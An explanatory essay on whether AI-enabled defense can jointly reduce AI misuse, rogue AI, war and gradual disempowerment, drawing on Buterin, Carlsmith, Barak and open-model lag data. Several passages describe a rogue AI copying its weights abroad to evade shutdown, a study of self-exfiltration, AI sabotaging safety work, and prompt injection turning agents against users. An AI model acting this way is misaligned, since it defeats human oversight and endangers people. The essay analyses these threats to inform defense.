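# Can AI-enabled defense stop AI misuse, rogue AI and conflict together?

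## What defensive AI is asked to prevent

Defensive AI is artificial intelligence used to protect computers, people and institutions from attack. Software companies use it to find flaws in their programs before intruders do. Biologists use it to design vaccines, and armies use it to steer interceptors toward incoming drones. Interest in these uses has grown along with worry about AI itself. Many researchers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning the deaths of millions of people or a lasting loss of human control over the future.

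Such a catastrophe could come by several routes, which differ in who does the harm and why. Some people hope that good defenses would block most of these routes at once. For example, making a water plant hard to break into hinders terrorists, foreign armies and AI systems that have escaped their developers' control. How many routes the same defenses could block depends on what each route involves.

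### Four routes

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause large-scale harm. An example would be a small group with little laboratory training using an AI model to make a contagious virus deadlier, then releasing it in an airport. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues included terrorists with AI-designed pathogens in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with input from more than 100 experts, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

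A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and acts against human control. For example, an AI agent working inside a software company might copy its own parameters to servers abroad, so that nobody at the company can switch it off, and then break into other computers to get money and processing power. Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This requires a system that has the necessary abilities, tends to use them against its overseers, and has been deployed where it has the opportunity. In one laboratory study they cite, a model that was given the chance copied code and parameters to new servers, after researchers had presented these files as the model's own. Staying in operation while people try to shut the system down would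 take many more steps.

States can go to war even if no terrorist misuses AI and no AI system disobeys its operators. Suppose a government builds a fleet of AI-directed drones that could destroy its neighbor's missile launchers within an hour. In the next crisis, the neighbor would have a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them, even if neither government wanted a war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a military AI race leads governments to rush into handing decisions to AI systems.

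The fourth route is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in each. This can happen without any attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the example of a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits. Such a state no longer depends on its citizens' work, so it has little incentive to ensure that they are represented.

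Other authors divide the field differently. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, treat accidents at careless organizations as a separate category. The routes also overlap in practice. A state can arm a terrorist group, and a rogue AI could pay people to do its laboratory work.

Still, solving one problem does not solve the rest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this is true of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. If an AGI gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage, a perfectly obedient one lets its owner take over the world. The paper adds that people may prevent a kind of catastrophe for some time and still suffer it later if the AI systems, institutions or people involved change.

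A hypothetical example shows why a broad defense is attractive under these conditions. If three independent routes each had a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 27 percent. Closing one route completely would lower that to 19 percent, while halving the risk on all three would lower it to 14 percent.

### What the routes have in common

AI misuse, rogue AI and conflict can cause harm through some of the same steps. A terrorist, a state with a biological weapon, or a rogue AI that has tricked a laboratory into making a pathogen must each obtain the pathogen, release it and get it into people's lungs. A respirator, which is a tight-fitting mask with a filter, works at the last step. The filter catches the particles in the same way whoever released them, because they are the same size.

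*The Four Pillars* (2025), by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, bases a plan for biodefense on the fact that any pathogen has to enter a body before it can do harm. A reusable rubber respirator that costs less than $50 typically keeps out 99 percent of incoming particles, including those of a pathogen nobody has seen before. The more familiar approach is to list the dangerous pathogens and develop drugs or vaccines against each. Snyder-Beattie thinks this works well for natural outbreaks but is hopeless against a determined adversary, who can choose an unlisted pathogen or modify a listed one. The Soviet bioweapons program engineered plague bacteria to resist more than 15 kinds of antibiotics.

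A hardened server is a similar case. Its owner has removed the vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use to break in or cause damage. This defense is *attacker-agnostic*, meaning that it works the same way against a criminal gang, an intelligence service, a rogue AI or any other attacker. A chatbot's refusal to answer questions about making biological viruses is not attacker-agnostic, because it hinders a terrorist who relies on that chatbot but not a state that has its own laboratories and virologists.

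A defense that works the same way against a gang and an intelligence service may not work equally well against both. An intelligence service can spend years looking for a vulnerability that a gang would never find, and it can also sabotage a warehouse where protective masks are stored.

A *common defeater* is a single development that would block several routes to catastrophe at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a defeater as a condition that cancels, weakens or prevents the justification for a belief. For example, someone sees a blue widget and believes that it is blue, then learns that a blue light is shining on it. The widget may still be blue, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so. In the debate about AI, a defeater would target arguments of the form "this attacker has the motive and the means, so expect a disaster."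 If enough people had respirators and wore them in time, that argument would fail for the terrorist, the state and the rogue AI together.

Masks would stop an attack only if the weapon is something people inhale. They are no use against drones or a blackout, so a common defeater for attacks in general would have to be a whole set of defenses. Gradual disempowerment has no obvious place in this scheme, since there may be no attack to block.

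The closest idea to a common defeater in the philosophical literature is in *AI Survival Stories*, where Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers may keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable any system with destructive goals. Any one of these is enough for humanity to survive. The paper compares the four to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat gets through only if the holes line up. It asks whether AI systems will destroy humanity and deliberately sets aside how. A common defeater acts on the means of attack, so it also covers human attackers.

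### The offense-defense balance

Whether a defense holds depends partly on cost. The *offense-defense balance* is the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of defending against it, for a given attacker, defender and goal. A value above 1 favors the defense.

Suppose a hospital spends $1 million on computer security, and a gang would have to spend $3 million to break in and lock up the patient records. The balance, attack cost divided by defense cost, is 3. If an AI tool cuts the gang's cost to $500,000 while the hospital's stays the same, the balance falls to 0.5, and attack is now cheaper than defense. If the hospital then gets the tool too and can buy the same level of protection for $100,000, the balance rises to 5, which is better than before AI. But the balance doesn't measure how many attackers can afford to try. More gangs can raise $500,000 than $3 million, so the hospital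 may face more break-ins than it did before.

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. In the late 1970s political scientists asked how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on offensive forces, and whether a state with a given army does better to strike first or to wait. They reasoned that where defense is cheap, states can make themselves safe without greatly endangering their neighbors. Critics later objected that the balance had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it. In reply, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

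Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea of an offense-defense balance to AI, with society as a whole as the defender instead of a state. They argue that the same AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. If so, analysts have to assess the balance separately for software, pathogens and drones.

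The balance between offense and defense can also shift as both sides invest more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe build simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software vulnerabilities. In both models, growing investment by both sides favors the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

Consider a toy model of software security in which an attacker and a defender each have the same probability *p* of finding a given vulnerability, independently of one another, and the defender immediately fixes any flaw it finds. The attacker gets in only by finding a flaw the defender missed, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). That is 9 percent when *p* is 0.1, 25 percent when *p* is 0.5, and 9 percent again when *p* is 0.9. So if AI greatly increases searching on both sides, security could get worse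 for a while before it gets better. If the defender is slow to fix flaws, the improvement comes later or not at all.

### Passive and AI-operated defenses

A *passive defense* needs no AI decision at the moment of use, even if AI helped to build it. A respirator is passive. So is a program that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. An AI may have written both the program and the proof, but a small piece of ordinary software can check the proof, and from then on nobody has to trust the AI that produced it. (People do still have to trust the specification.)

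In an *AI-operated defense*, an AI system watches, decides or acts while the defense is in use. Corsi and colleagues' examples include AI that detects fraud and AI that monitors for threats and unusual activity. An interceptor drone that picks its own targets is also an AI-operated defense. Many real defenses are mixtures. For example, a bank can run proved-correct code on its servers and have an AI system watch the traffic between them.

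Unlike a mask, AI-operated defense can respond to threats its builders did not foresee, but it also adds a way to fail. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or a database, and an AI agent that reads them may act against its own user. Bengio and colleagues regard this kind of attack as particularly hard to defend against. They also warn that agents built on the same base model may all fail in the same way, though they have little evidence of this from systems in use. Shared weaknesses matter even more when the attacker is a rogue AI, because the attacking and defending AIs could be copies of the same model.

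### Four questions and four views

Any proposed defense, whether it is a mask or an inspection regime for data centers, has to face the same questions:

1. Does it work against each kind of attacker? A lock that stops a gang may only delay an intelligence service.
2. Does it arrive in time? The fix for a vulnerability protects nobody until someone has installed it.
3. Does it cover enough of the world? Finland and Switzerland have built bomb shelters for all their citizens that also withstand biological and chemical threats. By Snyder-Beattie's estimate in *The Four Pillars*, shelters of this kind would cover about 0.2 percent of the world's population.
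4. Does it depend on an AI that might itself fail? This is the question that separates passive from AI-operated defenses.

Four views recur among people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe. Some want to build the defenses first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technology while deliberately favoring the kinds that protect over the kinds that cause harm. Others expect defense to win because defenders will have more AI than attackers, and will have it earlier. A third group objects that a defense has to work everywhere because an attack needs to succeed only once. Finally, some who study relations between states hold that stronger defenses do not by themselves prevent war, since two states have several offense-defense balances between them at once.

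## The case for building defenses first

The first argument for defensive acceleration is that developing a defense sooner shortens the time people are exposed to a threat, even if nobody suppresses the dangerous technology. Suppose a method for making a deadlier virus becomes available in 2030, and a vaccine against that virus in 2033. If each year without the vaccine carries a 5 percent chance of an attack, the chance of at least one attack before 2033 is about 14 percent. Finishing the vaccine a year earlier lowers that to just under 10 percent, and finishing it three years earlier means it is ready when the method becomes available.

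### Changing the order of inventions

Building defenses first is one form of *differential technology development*, which means speeding up technologies that reduce a risk relative to those that increase it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a version of the phrase in 2002 and returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg gives a much older example from ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi helped besieged cities defend themselves, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical.

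Sandberg doubts that bans are enough, partly because of what Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. The history of bans partly supports this. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when a single authority decides, but they tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but the code was too easy to copy. None of the bans Sandberg looked at was completely effective. Even if the full conjecture is wrong, the case for defense holds as long as bans fail to stop one or two catastrophic technologies.

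Even if a dangerous technology is bound to arrive, people may be able to build defenses against it first. For example, quantum computers could one day break much of today's encryption, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are preparing replacements that would resist them.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) use low-emission energy as their model in *Differential technology development*. Sustained investment made it a serious competitor to fossil fuels. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar panel falls about 20 percent each time the total number shipped doubles, so early buyers make later panels cheaper.

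The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. They also favor delaying or halting some risky technologies, but most later advocates concentrate on speeding up the protective ones because that doesn't require general agreement. One foundation can pay for a better vaccine even if every other funder thinks it is a waste of money, whereas a ban on a dangerous experiment fails if one laboratory ignores it.

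### Protection without a protector

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) turned this idea into a program and named it d/acc. The "d" stands for defense, but also for decentralization and democracy.

Buterin sorts defenses into four fields, two of which concern the physical world. Large-scale physical defense includes missile interceptors and resilient infrastructure. Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is the more underrated of the two, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. Biological defense includes clean indoor air, cheap tests and fast vaccines. The other two fields differ in how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers clear cases, such as a thief breaking into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Information defense helps people judge disputed ones, such as whether a politician's post is misleading.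 One example is Community Notes, which displays corrections on the social network X when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

Several imperfect defenses can work together. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out because buildings filter their air and about 60 percent of people wear masks when a pocket device detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. The arithmetic is plausible. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, halving transmission with filters and cutting the rest by 40 percent with masks and isolation would lower that number to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink.

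Buterin also claims that places which are easy to defend tend to be freer. His examples are Switzerland and the stateless societies of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, which were both protected by mountains. The open Eurasian steppe, where invasion was easy, produced nothing similar. He argues that people who are hard to attack have less need of a strong protector, who might never give up power, and less reason to police one another. If vaccines arrive quickly, for example, there is less pressure to punish people who spread a disease. The historical evidence is thin, because Buterin chose a handful of cases and credits Switzerland's survival partly to excellent political strategy. But his reasoning also applies to defenses other than mountains, and it explains why he would reject a defense that requires watching everyone.

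Unlike most other safety plans, d/acc demands that protection not concentrate power. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs)" are in charge, because the people in charge can be dangerous themselves. He notes that during the Covid pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Buterin also asked social media users whether they would rather let one group monopolize highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. In all nine polls, a majority chose delay, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The polls were small and reached only people who saw them online, so they are weak evidence of public opinion.

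### What defense cannot do in time

In the 2023 essay, Buterin conceded that these defenses did not yet deal with *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. He did not expect any group of people with hand-operated tools to compete with a system that thinks a thousand times faster. In the long term, he hopes people will merge with AI, starting with devices that connect brains to computers.

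Buterin's optimism also draws on problems that developed slowly. Smog and the thinning ozone layer did damage for years, so people had time to respond with better technology and new rules. They would not have that time if a catastrophe killed most people the first time it happened.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that there may be too little time. AGI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that, and the world would then have to slow dangerous work as well as speed up protection. *d/acc* offers two measures for that situation.

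Liability is the milder option. Buterin would make users pay for damage their AI causes, since they decide what it does. He would extend liability to the companies that build AI or offer it as a service, since many users could never pay for a catastrophe. A less familiar proposal would make owners liable when an AI hijacks their equipment, which would give a laboratory a financial reason to secure its DNA synthesizer. But liability does not cover militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and no court could collect damages after human extinction.

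If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, issue digital signatures every week. The same signatures would work on every device, so no one could practically shut down one country's machines while exempting another's army. Still, three organizations would hold an off switch for most of the world's AI, which fits awkwardly with a philosophy of decentralization.

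Both measures are meant to buy time for building defenses. Buterin calls them temporary stopgaps, because what requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Leaders of rival AI companies called for restraint in September 2026, but Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks competition could make a slowdown unlikely.

### Putting AI to work on defense

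A short delay is more useful if AI does much of the defensive work. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help build more capable systems, which speed up the next round. In the safety loop, people use AI systems that are already safe to use to get better at making stronger systems safe, judging how dangerous those systems are, and holding back when necessary. This gives them safe access to stronger systems, which can do more of the same work. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

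Carlsmith's first priority is to automate alignment research. He also wants AI to make the wider world harder to attack, for example by proving that software is secure, watching for rogue AI systems and developing cheap medical tests.

Such defenses affect how long people can use powerful AI safely. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but, given the precautions people have taken, cannot disempower humanity. An AI that could seize control of a world with weak computer security might fail in one with strong security. Better defenses therefore widen the sweet spot, and AI can help build those defenses.

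Carlsmith is not sure the sweet spot exists or would last long enough to matter. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad. Power-seeking AI systems may sabotage safety work while doing other jobs well. Any system that could help enough might already be able to take over. AI may also become good at speeding up AI research well before it becomes good at safety work.

Recent evidence makes that worry more pressing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concludes from a report by the AI evaluator METR that the AI developer Anthropic appears to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI has plausibly made capabilities advance twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to progress. If defensive work has not sped up by a similar amount, it is falling behind.

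Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2025) make a related proposal in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research organization Forethought. They want to speed up the development of tools that forecast dangers, help rivals negotiate, verify treaties, protect information and detect pandemics. They argue that when AI is improving quickly, speeding up a tool by a few months could be enough for it to arrive before the threat it addresses. People can do this by collecting training data, designing tests that help developers improve the tool, persuading AI companies to assign computing power, and preparing institutions to adopt it. In 2025, they suggested that about 30 percent of people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should already be focusing on this.

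They describe a more modest feedback loop than Carlsmith does. An early tool can produce good data for training its successor, so a head start may grow for a while. In the appendices, they acknowledge that companies might have built the same tool anyway, or that later AI might make the early work trivial to reproduce. But even a brief lead would be valuable if it came during a dangerous period.

### How the AI companies took up the language

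In May 2026, OpenAI announced its Rosalind Biodefense program in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, calling it a step toward "defensive acceleration in biology." The following month, in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company wrote that societies need AI's capabilities to strengthen resilience faster than they increase risk. This is the same idea as differential technology development. Anthropic's Project Glasswing takes a similar approach to software flaws.

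The companies kept the emphasis on defense but largely dropped the decentralization. OpenAI gives advanced capabilities to "vetted partners," so the company decides who counts as a defender. Carlsmith had also warned that talk of using AI for safety could provide cover for developers who push ahead with dangerous capabilities. Because this language is easy to adopt, a better measure of commitment would be how much computing power a company devotes to protection and whether it ever holds back a product until the defenses are ready.

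### The argument step by step

The case for building defenses first rests on six premises:

1. Some technologies that could cause a catastrophe will spread despite bans and safeguards. (The spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tests this.)
2. For each main means of attack there is an affordable defense that works against any attacker. (The evidence on software, pathogens and drones tests this.)
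3. People can tell in advance which technologies protect more than they endanger. (The fact that many tools serve both sides is the main challenge.)
4. With deliberate effort, defenses can reach the people who need them before the attack does. (The speed of software repairs and the size of mask stockpiles test this.)
5. AI can do much of the work before it is able to overpower people, and people can rely on the results. (Experiments on deception and sabotage by AI systems test this.)
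6. The defenses do not create an equal danger of their own, such as a guardian nobody can remove or a neighboring state that feels threatened. (The evidence on monitoring, arms races and lost human influence tests this.)

If all six hold, speeding up defenses lowers the risk from misuse, rogue AI and war together. The argument can still hold if some of them fail. If AI proves untrustworthy, for example, people can still make respirators and secure software without its help, though more slowly. Late defenses are a bigger problem, because the whole argument then depends on a delay such as Buterin's hardware pause.

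### Tools that serve both sides

A program that finds vulnerabilities is as useful to a thief as to the owner of the computer. An AI model that helps design a vaccine may also help someone modify a virus. If most important tools are like this, "build the defensive ones first" gives little guidance.

People have also badly misjudged the effects of technologies. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, predicted that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish research on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used the research to develop a stealth bomber. Both examples come from Sandberg, who supports differential technology development but thinks it works less well for general-purpose technologies, which include AI. Even a purely protective improvement can have unwelcome effects.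 Carlsmith notes that some proposals for restraining an AI race rely on states being able to sabotage each other's projects with cyberattacks, which better security would prevent.

Buterin replies that "defensive" is no worse a category than "freedom," which remains a useful word even though people disagree about whether taxes reduce freedom. This argument works for clear cases such as air filters, but general-purpose AI, which is at the center of the dispute, is not a clear case. Sandberg's more practical answer is that people can judge a technology fairly well when the danger comes from its defining feature, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for them to observe the effects. For example, physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

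Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would avoid part of the problem by choosing carefully which uses of AI to develop. Training a model to negotiate treaties probably does little to advance AI in general, whereas automating one area of research may help automate others. They would weigh that side effect against the benefit of having the tool early. They also recommend training goals that improve the protective skill while advancing other capabilities as little as possible, though they accept that a tool can do more good than harm even if it advances them somewhat.

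Developers can give defenders first access to tools that remain dangerous in the wrong hands, as OpenAI does in biology. A tool that finds software vulnerabilities then favors defense as long as defenders can repair their software before attackers get a comparable model. The amount of protection depends on how long the defenders' lead is and how much more computing power they have than attackers.

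## The case that defenders will have more AI, and have it earlier

Some people doubt that defense needs a special program. They expect companies, governments and ordinary users who want to be safe to have most of the capable AI, while criminals get weaker systems, and get them later. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took this view in a 2024 interview with TIME, describing the contest as "my good AI against your bad AI." He expects smarter, better-behaved AIs to take down any badly behaved AI that someone builds, by accident or on purpose, much as police and armies deal with violent people.

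LeCun also wanted developers to release AI as openly as possible, so that society progresses quickly and "the bad guys always trail behind." His interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, but nobody would have one in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that many Americans already own very powerful weapons. But the bad guys can download an open model on the day it comes out, so his policy gives defenders no head start. Defenders would have to rely on greater numbers and more computing power to win.

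Getting AI to defenders earlier can conflict with getting them more of it. If a company gives only a few security firms access to a new model for the first six months, those firms get a lead, but hospitals and small software companies have to wait as long as criminals do.

### Relative power

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive a superintelligence with hostile aims. He compares it to North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. A country with that arsenal might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea is poor and isolated because other states are much stronger. He concludes that the damage a hostile actor can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. If the only superintelligence wanted to destroy humanity, people would be doomed, but they might survive if many other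 superintelligences were working for them.

As a first approximation, Barak measures this power in computing power, which people can use for attack, defense or ordinary business. Suppose attackers have 1 percent of the world's computing power and defenders use 5 percent for protection. Defenders can then stop every attack as long as stopping it takes at most five times as much computing power as launching it, which is an offense-defense balance of 0.2 or more. So defenders with enough resources can be safe even where the balance favors attack. But if the balance is 0.01, they need a hundred times the attackers' computing power, which would be all the computing power in the world.

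Barak gives several reasons to think defenders can achieve the required multiple. Intelligence increases what attackers can do with their resources, but only by a finite factor. The difficulty of an attack may also rise faster than its size. For example, killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. In attacks such as Pearl Harbor and September 11, better intelligence would often have helped the defenders most. And if most superintelligent systems do what people want, Barak expects them to discover dangerous technologies before the hostile ones do, which leaves time to prepare. He doesn't estimate the multiple, which probably differs between a computer virus and a biological one.

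Barak also does not expect the balance to hold without deliberate effort. The first of his six thoughts is that AI safety will not solve itself, and he wants safety work to always receive a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power.

### Has the balance ever changed much?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues from history that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance between attack and defense has a lot to prove. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any visible rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population that dies in war swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but shows almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to aircraft.

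He thinks this may be because attackers also have to defend. An invading army must hold the land it takes, and hackers need to keep other hackers out of their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore leaves attackers more vulnerable too.

War deaths are a poor measure of the offense-defense balance, though. Machine guns and barbed wire made conquest much harder in the First World War, but millions still died. Tabarrok's explanation also fits a rogue AI, which would have servers to protect, better than a terrorist who expects to die in the attack and has little to defend. And the balance between two armies can stay the same while a single person becomes able to kill many more people.

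Long-run stability in computer security took work. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, recall in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Software companies recovered by paying people who reported vulnerabilities, improving browsers and operating systems, and fixing flaws faster. They also adopted fuzzers, programs that feed other software large numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers find far more vulnerabilities than a person could, and anyone can download one, but they became mainly a defensive tool because defenders had the money to run them and deeper access to the software.

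### Defending downstream of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor want society to repeat this kind of work for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the main defenses against misuse cannot be inside the AI model, because the model often lacks the context to tell what a request is for. A request for a persuasive email may not show whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the theft whether or not an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of the same measures to protect against an AI that acts against its users' intentions, though they consider a catastrophe caused by such an AI far more speculative than misuse.

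They call their strategy *resilience*, meaning the capacity of a system to absorb harm and keep working. They reject *nonproliferation*, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licenses or a ban on open-weight models. Nonproliferation depends on a single barrier that a leaked file or a cheaper training method can break, while resilience spreads protection across many organizations. Some of their proposals, such as early warning systems and legal protection for researchers, would help however AI develops. Others, including open releases, would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The essay leaves out military AI, so it barely covers war between states.

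Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI changes the economy slowly because organizations take a long time to adopt it. This is a problem for defense because hospitals and power companies must go through that slow process, while an attacker, as they acknowledge, can skip it. They do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they call for investment in AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. So they share much of the defensive program and mainly object to restrictions on AI itself. LeCun comes closest to the view that defense will follow from progress.

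### When more AI on both sides helps attackers first

Even equal access to new AI could leave defenders worse off for a time, because growing investment on both sides favors attackers at first. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, trace this to gaps in the defense. When both sides spend little, the defender leaves many weak points uncovered and the attacker needs to find only one. Cost was probably one reason France had not extended the Maginot Line, its border fortifications, along the Belgian border, and that gap helped Germany get around the line in 1940. If both sides had had twice the money, France might have closed the gap. Once the defender has covered every point, extra spending by the attacker achieves little.

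For software, the weak points are vulnerabilities. The toy model in which each side finds a flaw with probability *p* can also show what more AI or earlier AI would change, once *p* depends on effort. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a side that spends effort *t* on searching finds any given one with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*t*). (All the numbers are illustrative.) The formula builds in diminishing returns, because a searcher who has found most of the flaws keeps running into the same ones. As before, the two sides search independently and the defender patches at once, so with equal effort the expected number of flaws that the attacker knows and the defender has not patched is

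100(1 − e^(−*t*))e^(−*t*).

The second column of the table shows this number. The next two columns show it for versions of the model in which the defender has more AI or has it earlier. In the third column, the defender's effort is always five times the attacker's. In the fourth, the defender puts in 3 units of effort before the attacker begins, and from then on both sides put in the same effort.

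| Attacker's effort *t* | Same effort | Defender makes five times the effort | Defender starts 3 units ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 5 | under 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.03 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

With equal effort, the number of usable flaws peaks at about 25 near *t* = 0.7 and then falls almost to zero. With five times the effort, there is still a dangerous period, but the peak is about 7 and comes earlier, at *t* = 0.2. The head start cuts the number of usable flaws by 95 percent at every level of effort. This large benefit supports the optimists, provided defenders use their lead to search and patch.

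In Garfinkel and Dafoe's own, simpler model, the number of flaws each side finds rises in proportion to effort until none remain, and the resulting curve has the same shape. They also considered the case where both sides tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. This could happen if attackers and defenders use similar AI models. But programmers keep adding flaws. If AI lets a company write ten times as much code, it may add flaws faster than the defender can find them, and the defender would then never reach the part of the curve that favors it.

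The result also fails where a defender cannot cover every point of attack. Suppose each of a warship's interceptors has an 80 percent chance of hitting its target. If the ship fires 10 interceptors at 10 missiles, about 2 missiles get through. With 100 of each, about 20 do, which puts the ship in far more danger even though the ratio is unchanged. Adding enough interceptors to block every path probably would not work, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth in missile numbers on both sides to keep favoring attack.

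### How long is the head start?

The delay before an open-weight model matches the best closed ones is a rough measure of how far ahead defenders are. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can choose who uses it and cut off criminals. Once a model's weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can withdraw the model.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. The gap grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different general index, the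 research group Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026.

Skill at hacking matters more to attackers than general ability, and open-weight models seem to lag further behind the frontier in hacking. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimates the lag at six to seven months, using a version of Epoch's index for cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

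The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public data, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, even unintentionally, to questions that are already on the internet. If so, the public benchmarks understate the lag.

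It is less clear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that open models are catching up. Mozilla used data on *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that their time horizon was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

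Progress in closed models may have sped up since then. In November 2026 METR, which collects the time-horizon data, reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). At that rate, a lag of *L* months contains *L*/3.6 doublings, so the defender's model can handle tasks 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long as the lagging model can. The table applies this formula to the lags above. It assumes that METR's rate holds for the skill in question, which nobody has shown for biology, for example.

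| What the lag measures | Lag | Doublings | Defender's task length relative to the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model, December 2026 | 3.1 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months | 1.1 | 2.2 times |
| Hacking | 6–7 months | 1.7–1.9 | 3.2–3.8 times |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 2.2–2.8 | 4.7–6.9 times |

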